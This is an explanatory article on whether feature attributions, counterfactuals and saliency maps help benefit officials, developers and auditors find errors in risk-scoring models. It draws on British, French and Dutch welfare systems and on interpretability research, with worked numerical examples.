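# Can explanations of machine-learning outputs help public bodies find errors?

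## What is an explanation of a model's output, and who is meant to use it to find mistakes?

Public bodies in several countries use machine-learning models to choose which cases their officials should examine. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model over requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and refers the riskiest to an employee before it pays. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) sets out how France's family-benefits offices score households for the risk that they have been overpaid. In both countries an official makes the decision and is also expected to notice if the model has picked out the wrong case.

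In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced a particular output, for instance that irregular earnings raised a claimant's risk score. Explanations are often proposed as a way to help people notice a model's mistakes. Whether they do depends on the model, the mistake and who is looking.

### Models, features and scores

A model is a calculation that turns data about a case into an output. Programmers supply past cases with known results, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those results. Each item of input data, such as declared income or months at the present address, is called a feature, and the result the model should predict is called the target. A risk model usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the public body sends cases that score above some threshold to an official.

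The model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 is unusually well documented, because the city gave journalists the model and its code and accidentally disclosed real training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the training cases as welfare recipients whom the city had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The model used 500 decision trees to turn 315 features into a score. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case that ends in a value. Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions each, and each new tree corrected the errors of those before it. The software added up the values and scaled the total. A person can follow one of these trees but can't follow all 500 in their head.

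The French model, a logistic regression, is simpler. It gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weights that apply to the household, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of about 0.41 gives a score of 0.60. At the other extreme, a neural network passes the data through layers of small calculations with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, hardly any of which have a meaning a person could name.

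Many government systems are far from that extreme. When the Dutch national auditor asked ministries for their most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms, no more than 10% of those reported were sophisticated, and the auditors could examine all of them, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021). These findings are five years old and cover only what ministries chose to report. In a 2024 Dutch inventory, the most common AI techniques were image recognition (80 systems) and speech and text recognition (70), according to IO+'s *Government's increasing use of artificial intelligence*. Such tools generally run on neural networks, but they are typically used to spot ships on camera or black out names in documents. The models that score people in Rotterdam and France use decision trees or weighted sums, while DWP withholds the design of its own.

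### A claim with a score of 0.60

In an invented case, a woman of 58 works irregular hours in a shop, receives a benefit that depends on her income, and has moved house twice in two years. A model scores her claim at 0.60 for risk of overpayment. The threshold is 0.50, so the claim goes to an official for review.

If the scores are well calibrated, 60 of every 100 claims with this score contain an overpayment, so even a model that works as intended will send the official many claims with nothing wrong in them. Real models can be much weaker. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found its model only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. Below, an output is wrong if it flags a claim that the office paid correctly or does not flag one that it overpaid.

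The official could receive several sorts of explanation. A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the score. In this case, the two moves contributed most and the irregular income somewhat less. A counterfactual explanation states how a different input would have changed the output. With one move instead of two, the score would have been 0.48 and the claim would have gone through. Both are usually post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method computes them afterwards for a model that people cannot read. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out the irony of remedying one opaque algorithm by adding a second algorithm on top of it. A language model can also supply a written rationale, which gives reasons in ordinary prose.

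A readable model, also called inherently interpretable, needs no second method to explain it because a person can follow its calculation. The Caf says it chose logistic regression partly because it is readable. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam had the same aim when it built a model to screen welfare applications, using 15 features and a technique called an Explainable Boosting Machine.

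Explanations also differ in scope. An attribution for the woman's claim concerns one output, whereas a list of every feature and its weight, like the one the Caf has published, describes the whole model. An outsider can learn from the list that having a student child in the household raises the French score, other things being equal, but can't learn anything about a particular family.

Explanations have two limits. First, an explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model computed. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model has no such feature. Second, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Martens and colleagues also note that explaining why the system refused someone credit does not explain why that person is a poor credit risk. Similarly, the woman's two moves may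 fully explain her score, but the official could not tell from them whether she received too much money.

Finding errors is only one reason people ask for explanations. Martens and colleagues also list winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions to those affected, improving the model and learning about the world. An explanation that helps a system win acceptance may be poor at exposing its faults.

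### Five ways to be wrong

Any of the following could lie behind the score of 0.60.

| Kind of error | In the woman's claim |
|---|---|
| Wrong input data | The system holds a monthly income of £2,100; her payslip shows £1,200. |
| Too much weight on one feature | Her two moves account for most of the score, although people who move are hardly more likely to be overpaid. |
| A relevant fact left out | She reported her new hours by letter and the office adjusted her payments, but the model has no feature for letters. |
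| Wrong training target | The model learned from past investigations, so 0.60 is the chance that an official would have opened one, and not the chance of an overpayment. |
| Higher error rates for one group | Among people with correct payments, the model flags those over 55 twice as often as younger claimants. |

Even a simple model can give a factor too much weight. For two decades Dutch authorities used a points-based fraud scorecard on hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, and Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found no evidence behind its weights. Relevant facts are also sometimes left out of a model deliberately. The Caf removed nationality from its model at the outset because it was sensitive, while acknowledging that the benefit rules differ for foreign nationals and that this can lead to overpayments.

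The training target deserves the most suspicion, because records of past investigations are already on file and seem a plausible choice. But officials chose whom to investigate, and if they looked harder at one sort of person, a model that fits those records will reproduce that bias. Rotterdam trained its model on such records. Amsterdam's target was "investigation worthiness", which is an official's judgement about a case and may differ from what a full check would find. The Caf used a more expensive method. It trained its model on 12,000 files that staff had selected at random and checked, and the target was an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. Of those files, 18% met that description.

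DWP's own analysis showed that its advances model referred claimants aged 45 and over, and those who were not UK nationals, for review too often, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The department nonetheless judges the concerns about discrimination to be minimal. A high referral rate is a warning sign, but working out the error rate also requires knowing how many of the people referred had done nothing wrong. Braun and colleagues lacked this information in Rotterdam. They could change a person's recorded gender and see how the score changed, but without outcomes for each group they could not tell which group the model was wrong about more often.

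Whether an explanation can help an official find an error depends on where the error leaves evidence. A single file can reveal a mistyped income or a forgotten letter, but not a wrong prediction target. Even if the attribution for the woman's claim were perfectly faithful to the model, the official reading it could not tell that the model predicts investigations when it should predict overpayments.

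### Who is in a position to look

The reviewer is the person who sees the model's output and may accept or reject it. The EU's AI Act makes this oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) raises detailed questions about over-reliance. In a benefits office, the reviewer is the caseworker. She has the file, can ask for payslips and can ring the claimant, so she can find wrong data and missing facts. However, she handles one claim at a time and cannot work out an error rate from a single claim.

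Some public bodies deliberately give caseworkers no explanation. DWP mixes the model's referrals with a random control group and does not tell staff the risk rating or whether a model made the referral. The Netherlands Court of Audit found an agency whose system flagged a problem with an application but withheld the reason so that assessors would carry out their own checks. Officials then check the claim, not the model. An official who never sees the score cannot defer to it, but also cannot report that it rests on something absurd.

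Developers and auditors can inspect the weights, question the target and compare error rates across thousands of cases, but they don't see the woman's letter unless someone passes it on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds this division into a scheme for overseeing AI in hiring. One set of people watches individual applicants, another watches for shifts between groups, and a third judges whether the problems they report are real fairness issues. All of them report to one another. The reason for dividing the work this way also applies to benefits.

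An appeal body, such as a tribunal, sees only decisions that someone contests. Claimants can appeal against a refused advance in the ordinary way, and DWP has no separate appeal process for the model. Since the official did not know about the score, she will not mention it in her reasons, and the tribunal may never learn that a model was involved. If the model wrongly flags someone and the official clears them, they have no refusal to appeal against, so appeals miss this kind of mistake.

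The person affected knows the facts of the claim best but knows the least about the model. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, DWP is now testing a second model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review, and says that some of its criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems reported to it by 70 government organisations were in the public register. Even well-resourced outsiders struggle to get information. Braun and colleagues needed nearly two years to get their material on Rotterdam, which was the only city among dozens to give them that much.

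### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The error-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject. Over-reliance is accepting an output when it is wrong. Suppose an official reviews 100 claims with a score of 0.60, of which 40 contain no overpayment. If she clears 10 of those 40 and cuts the benefit in the other 30, her error-detection rate is 25% and she has over-relied on the model in the other 75% of those claims.

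The rate at which officials reject wrong flags is useless on its own, because an official who rejects every flag scores 100% but misses all 60 real overpayments. A fair test also counts the correct outputs that reviewers reject, and it needs an independent way to know which outputs were correct.

Such knowledge is scarce in practice. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. It gets this figure by comparing officials' decisions on the model's referrals with their decisions on the control group. The officials do not know which group a case comes from, so their expectations cannot inflate the result. But DWP treats their decisions as correct, so the comparison cannot show how often the officials are wrong. Overpaid claims with low scores are even harder to count, because no reviewer sees them unless the office also checks cases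 at random, as the Caf does with 6,000 files a year.

Policies tend not to address this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) observes that policies rule out rubber-stamping but offer no standard for telling whether oversight is meaningful. Studies of explanations often measure something easier, such as whether people trust the system or feel satisfied with the explanation. Neither measure shows whether people can use the explanation to find mistakes. The official in the example could find the attribution clear, rate it highly in a questionnaire and still accept all 40 wrong flags.

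Explanations may increase people's trust in a model without helping them find its errors. Martens and colleagues argue that a convincing explanation can create an illusion of understanding, and that hindsight strengthens it because people who have read the reasons believe they would have predicted the output themselves. This mechanism is plausible, but their position paper reports no experiment. In one of their invented cases, a judge throws out a plea agreement because unstable work and a criminal record were the most important features in a reoffending prediction, even though the model had predicted a low risk.

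Warranted trust is a more useful notion. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes it as including the ability to judge when to rely on a system's outputs and when to reject them. Reviewers with this kind of trust must trust correct outputs more than wrong ones. Testing whether they do requires establishing which outputs were wrong and counting how many of them the reviewers rejected.

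## How is an explanation computed, and what can it not show?

Most methods for explaining a single output run the model again on altered versions of the case and record how the output changes. They differ in which alterations they try and how they combine the results, so they can produce different explanations for the same case.

Take the woman of 58 again, with a model far simpler than any real one. It has two yes-or-no features: an income mismatch, meaning that the income she declared differs from the income her employer reported, and a recent change of address. The model gives these scores:

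| | No recent address change | Recent address change |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes match | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Income mismatch | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Her claim has both features and scores 0.60, above the threshold of 0.50. The baseline is 0.10, the score of a claim with neither feature. A feature attribution has to divide the rise of 0.50 from the baseline between the two features. The mismatch alone adds 0.20 and the move alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when a claim has both.

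### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who incurred it. In an attribution, the features replace the players and the score replaces the cost. The method adds the features to the baseline in every possible order and averages, for each feature, how much the score changes when it is added.

If the mismatch comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and the move then raises it from 0.30 to 0.60. If the move comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, and the mismatch then raises it from 0.20 to 0.60. So the mismatch adds 0.20 in one order and 0.40 in the other, an average of 0.30. The move adds 0.30 and 0.10, an average of 0.20. The two shares sum to 0.50, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

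For feature *i* in a model with *n* features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used method SHAP on this formula. They showed that the formula is the only way to split a score into a sum of shares and meet three conditions. The shares and the baseline must add up to the score, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

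The shares are easy to interpret when the model is a weighted sum. If the features are independent, each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the claimant's value and the average value. The French family-benefits model calculates a weighted sum and then converts it into a probability. Its weights are published, so anyone who had the averages could calculate such shares, at least for the sum.

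When features interact, the shares are easy to misread. The mismatch has a share of 0.30, but without it the woman's score would fall by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that, unless a model simply adds up its features, the shares are a poor guide to which change in the data would change the prediction most. Its example is a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. If a case has the values 2 and 10, the output is 20 and the formula gives each feature a share of 10.

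Real models also have too many features to try every combination. Rotterdam's model has 315, and the number of possible combinations has 95 digits. General-purpose software therefore tries only a sample of them. Martens and colleagues give an example in which two runs on the same case, differing only in the random seed, list different features as important. Faster methods exist for decision trees, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found it unclear what one such method assumed about the data, and learned the answer from Lundberg by email.

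### Baselines and correlated features

A model that uses income as an input can't run without a value for it, so the software must substitute a value for any absent feature. In the worked example, it substituted matching incomes and no recent move. Suppose the office instead compares the woman with a claimant who has also just moved, perhaps because most claimants in her town have. The baseline score is now 0.20. The address change gets a share of zero because it no longer distinguishes her from the baseline, and the mismatch gets the whole rise of 0.40.

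Both attributions explain the same model's score for the same claim, but they use different baselines. One explains why the claimant scores higher than a settled claimant with matching incomes, and the other explains why she scores higher than a recent mover with matching incomes. An official who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which comparison is being made.

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses averages instead of a single comparison case. The value of a set of features is the average score of the claims that have them, so each feature's share depends on which features tend to occur together. For example, a second model might ignore addresses and give 0.60 to any claim with a mismatch and 0.10 to any other. If one claim in ten has both a mismatch and a recent move, and the other nine have neither, the average score is 0.15. Among claims with a recent move, like the woman's, the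 average is 0.60, because they all have a mismatch too. Her address change therefore gets half of the rise, 0.225, although the model doesn't use addresses. With the original baseline, the mismatch would get 0.50 and the address change nothing.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found this effect in a linear model they trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the averaging method gave shares to the other seven too. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients had exactly the same values, all ten features got identical shares. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a feature it does not use.

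Lundberg and Lee's practical methods often avoid the problem by treating the features as independent. But the software scores combinations that may never occur, such as, in the imagined data, a mismatch without a move, and the training data provides no way to check whether those scores make sense. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer an explicit comparison case, which guarantees that unused features get zero. Someone still has to choose the case, and a public body should give a written reason for its choice.

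### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME makes many variants of the case by randomly switching parts of it off and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to variants close to the original, then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results. The weights in that simple model are the explanation. The fit minimises

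Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where f(z) is the real model's score for variant *z*, g(z) is the surrogate's, and π(z) shrinks as the variant moves further from the original case.

With two features there are only four possible claims. If all four count equally, the best-fitting surrogate assigns 0.30 to the mismatch and 0.20 to the address change, the same as the Shapley shares, but it puts the woman's score at 0.55 instead of 0.60. If each altered feature halves a claim's weight in the fit, the figures become 0.33 and 0.23. As the weighting concentrates on her claim, they approach 0.40 and 0.30, the amounts her score falls when each feature is removed alone. Lundberg and Lee worked out a weighting that always reproduces the Shapley values, and they criticise LIME's usual settings as rules of thumb.

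In larger models the random choice of variants adds some uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to it, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An office could check how much the explanation varies by running LIME several times on the same claim. This need not take long, since Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

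A more basic difficulty is that a weighted sum may fit the model's outputs badly even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the reader. A poor fit would give an official good reason to disregard the explanation.

### Gradient-based maps

In a neural network, software can usually calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. Calculating it for every pixel of an image produces a map of where small changes would affect the output most. Gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. If a network's risk score rises with the size of an income mismatch up to £500 and then levels off, the gradient at £900 is zero, even though the mismatch raised the score.

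*Integrated Gradients*, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a baseline input x′ and moving in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In practice the software takes small steps, and 20 to 300 of them bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). The shares add up to the score minus the baseline score.

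Suppose a network computes the woman's score as 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.20ab, where *a* is the mismatch and *b* is the address change, and each runs from 0 to 1. This formula gives all four scores in the table. At her claim, the plain gradients are 0.40 for the mismatch and 0.30 for the address change. Integrated Gradients gives 0.30 and 0.20, which again match the Shapley shares.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) points out that the user has to supply the baseline here too. For images, it is usually a black picture. The formula multiplies each pixel's result by its difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets zero. On a scanned payslip, the white paper would get the entire share and the black ink none. The method also doesn't work on decision trees, because their scores jump from one value to the next, so it would have been no use on Rotterdam's model.

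*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit that applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, using the shares to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing, though the theorem does not mean that these methods always fail. When the user has a definite question, running the model repeatedly to answer it can work better. For example, anyone who wants to know the woman's score without the mismatch can remove the mismatch, rerun the model and get 0.20.

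### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation turns such a question into a search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered case x′ that comes close to a desired score y′ while differing as little as possible from the real case x. They minimise

λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

and increase λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d determines which changes count as small.

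Their test on data about American law students shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would bring the prediction up to average. Using plain squared distance, the search gave a grade average of 8.4, far beyond the usual four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. When they divided each change by how much the feature typically varies, the search left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

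In the woman's claim, either change alone is enough. Her score would have been 0.20 with matching incomes and 0.30 without the move. Both statements are true, but an official who sees only the one about the move has no particular reason to ask for a payslip. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals for this reason.

They also found counterfactuals in which a Black student would have had to be white to get an average prediction, which showed that the network's output depended on race. A counterfactual that didn't mention race would not have shown that the output was independent of it. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

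### Identical inputs, identical explanations

A hypothetical second claimant has exactly the same data as the woman. He declared £1,200 a month, his employer reported £2,100, he has recently moved, and he scores 0.60. But he earns £2,100 and the office has overpaid him, whereas the woman earns the £1,200 she declared and a payroll clerk typed the wrong figure.

Both people get shares of 0.30 and 0.20 and the same counterfactuals, because the explanation is computed only from the model and the input, which are the same for both. Better software would not distinguish the two claims, and neither would a readable model, because its calculation would also be the same for both. A reviewer could tell the claims apart only by checking the payslips.

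The score is some evidence if the model is well calibrated, but splitting the 0.60 into a baseline and two shares gives her no further reason to believe or doubt it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a general version of this. It treats an explanation as a function of the features and the prediction, and considers an ideal reader who has both and knows how they relate to the truth across all cases. The explanation cannot improve that reader's decisions on average, because it gives the reader no new information. Real officials are not ideal readers, so an explanation might still help them use what is in the file. The paper also proposes ways to measure how much it helps.

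Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactuals, which describe what a belief depends on, though the belief may be false. In their example, someone trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. It may be true that the extra trust would vanish if the person's birthday were different, but that doesn't show whether Capricorns are trustworthy.

Identical cases can also have different outcomes that no reviewer could have predicted. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with the same features and the same recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The bank has to decide before any default happens, whereas an overpayment has usually already happened by the time an official reviews the claim, and a document may prove it.

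### When an explanation helps a reviewer look in the right place

The best reply to this argument is that, although the evidence comes from outside, an explanation can help a reviewer find it. If the official sees that the mismatch accounts for most of the rise in the woman's score, the official may ask for the payslip first. It shows £1,200, so the official corrects the record, and the model now scores the claim at 0.20. The payslip showed that the record was wrong, but the explanation may have saved the official from searching the whole file. Wachter and colleagues propose much the same use for counterfactuals, to guide people checking their own data for mistakes.

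General knowledge is sometimes enough to spot a model's error from an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. It relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. Anyone can see that the word has nothing to do with atheism, but only because they already know something about the subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that without such knowledge, an explanation can improve people's understanding of the model, but not of the right answer or of where the model is wrong.

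For the payslip check to work, the official must have evidence that the model lacked, or be able to get it with reasonable effort. The explanation must name something she can compare with that evidence, such as "income mismatch", rather than list 300 small weights. The explanation must also be faithful enough to the model to point her to the right document. If she already checks payslips on every claim, the explanation saves her no work.

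The error must also involve a feature that the model uses. If the model has no feature for a letter about new hours, no share or counterfactual would point to the letter, and the official would have to think of it herself.

Finally, the fact the official checks must bear on the overpayment. Proof of a house move does not show whether a claimant was overpaid, whereas a payslip can. Fok and Weld describe two ways this can go wrong. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as when a clerical error produces a convincing mismatch, or right for a bad reason. If the official dismisses a flag because house moves seem irrelevant, she may miss an overpayment that happened for another reason. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to examine the claim from scratch.

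Fok and Weld conclude that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. They regard faithfulness as less important for a single decision, since even an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning may lead someone to a sound check. Guo and colleagues disagree about verification, arguing that an explanation that reveals nothing directly about the answer can still help if it leads people to make better use of information that only they have. The payslip example supports them, because the official finds the error even though the attribution verifies nothing. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fok and Weld also count an explanation as useful if it only reduces the effort of checking.

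Outside knowledge can be mistaken. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used simulated advice rather than real cases, participants were more likely to agree with a prediction when the explanation matched their intuitions. An official who already distrusts people who move often could take the address change's 0.20 share as confirmation and never ask for the payslip.

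## Do explanations of neural networks reveal faults in the network?

A developer or auditor who suspects a fault in the model has no document to check it against, unlike an official who misreads an attribution and can still ask for the payslip. Researchers can test whether explanations help developers and auditors by building a network with a known fault and seeing whether the explanations show it. Julius Adebayo and various colleagues published three studies of this kind between 2018 and 2022. All three used networks that classify images, so the results apply more directly to tools that read pictures or scanned documents than to models that score people from tables of data.

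### Maps that survive the loss of the network

Developers often explain an image classifier with a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to the output. The gradient-based maps described earlier are saliency maps. A map that traces the bird in a photograph looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the network at all.

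In their main check, they replaced the trained numbers in a network's layers with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the first, and redrew the map at each step. A fully randomised network retains nothing of its training, so if its map still matches the original, the original map did not reflect what the network had learned. In a separate check, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised the labels of more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If maps reflect what a network has learned, this network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

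Plain gradient maps changed as they should in both checks, and so did the coarser maps that Grad-CAM computes from a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, produced almost the same map for the trained network and the random one. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

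After randomisation, the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird, because the method's formula includes the pixel values themselves. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, no longer matched those in the original map. A reader could easily have missed this change when looking at the pictures, but would have noticed it when comparing the numbers.

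Passing these checks proves that a map depends on the network, but the map could still highlight the wrong pixels. Failing them is not quite conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Researchers still use the 2018 check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising its network changed the maps a great deal, and concludes that the maps show what the model really sees, but the check cannot establish that.

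### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined faults that can arise by accident. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network learned the backgrounds and could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy.

The attribution maps revealed this fault. Maps from 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference map based on the background alone, where 1 means the maps are identical.

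The explanations were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training images, then compared attributions for the same image from two networks, one trained on its correct label and one on the wrong label. The attributions looked alike, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. A benefits office has the same problem if some of its past cases were wrongly labelled as fraud.

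To create another fault, the researchers again randomised layers, and guided backpropagation and several related methods again failed to detect it. Finally, they gave networks unfamiliar kinds of images, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. The maps often looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the two sets of maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

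The researchers also asked 54 people, recruited as ordinary users rather than officials, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the network's outputs and one of three kinds of attribution map, then rated whether they would recommend the product from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a sound network were 4, 4 and 3, depending on the kind of map. For a network trained on wrong labels they were 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly cited the wrong breed names rather than the maps as their reason. For the network that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the network.

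Many people can recognise familiar dog breeds, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently in a task where they have no such knowledge. An official looking at a score of 0.60 can't tell at a glance whether it is wrong, so she lacks the clue that most of these participants used.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in 2020 knew to look at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered a tester who does not know where to look. A spurious signal is something in the training data that goes along with the right answer but has no real connection to it. In one of their experiments, the network sorted X-rays of hands into age groups, and they stamped a hospital tag on every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions they used a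 pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to an ordinary image switched the output to the matching group more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no signal did so 10% of the time or more.

When the tester already suspected the tag and gave the faulty network a tagged image, the maps highlighted the tag. For the hand X-rays, maps from four methods had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network was sound and did not use it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to a tester who was looking for it.

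A tester who does not suspect the tag would probably look at ordinary images without one. On such images, the researchers compared maps from the faulty network with maps from a sound one. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But a tester would need a sound copy of the network to see that the maps differed, and even then the difference would not point to the tag, because the tag is not in the images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that testers cannot rely on the methods to reveal an unknown signal.

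They then ran an experiment with 200 people, again users and not officials, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others. The participants saw a saliency map (SmoothGrad), a measure of how much the network relied on named concepts (TCAV), the training images with the most influence on the output, or no explanation. These are the median ratings for a dog-breed classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

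| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty network 3, neither recommending nor rejecting it. People who saw no explanation rated it one point higher, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. However, one-point differences deserve caution, because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty network one point higher than the sound one.

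This study matters most to public bodies because nobody gives an agency a list of its model's faults. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Suppose a benefits office trains a network on scanned letters, and the branch that investigated far more people than the others had a scanner that produced greyish pages. The network could learn to treat grey pages as a sign of risk. An auditor who suspects the scanner can check without an explanation, by scanning the same letters on another machine and comparing the scores. An auditor who has never thought of the scanner needs an explanation most, but the explanations in these experiments did not work for someone in that position.

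A spurious signal may be easier to spot in a table of data than in an image, because each feature in a table has a name. A reader would question an attribution that gave a large share to "branch code" more readily than one that highlighted a slightly grey background. Adebayo and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend beyond images.

### When methods disagree

An auditor who distrusts one explanation might check it against one from a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according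 to another.

The researchers measured disagreement in several ways, including

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

along with stricter versions that also require the features to have the same rank or the same sign. They applied six methods, among them LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, and had seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but this is partly arithmetic. Any two lists of five features chosen from seven must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6.

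The explanation methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where each word is a feature. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top features. The methods also tended to disagree at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

Explanation methods can agree without being accurate. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed on the COMPAS models, but SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, so the two methods are hardly independent. When methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, since they may use different baselines or be designed to answer different questions, but an auditor who sees two different lists still has to choose between them.

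To find out how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists (again, not officials) pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the two disagreed and one came from the version of SHAP, participants picked that one two times out of three. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

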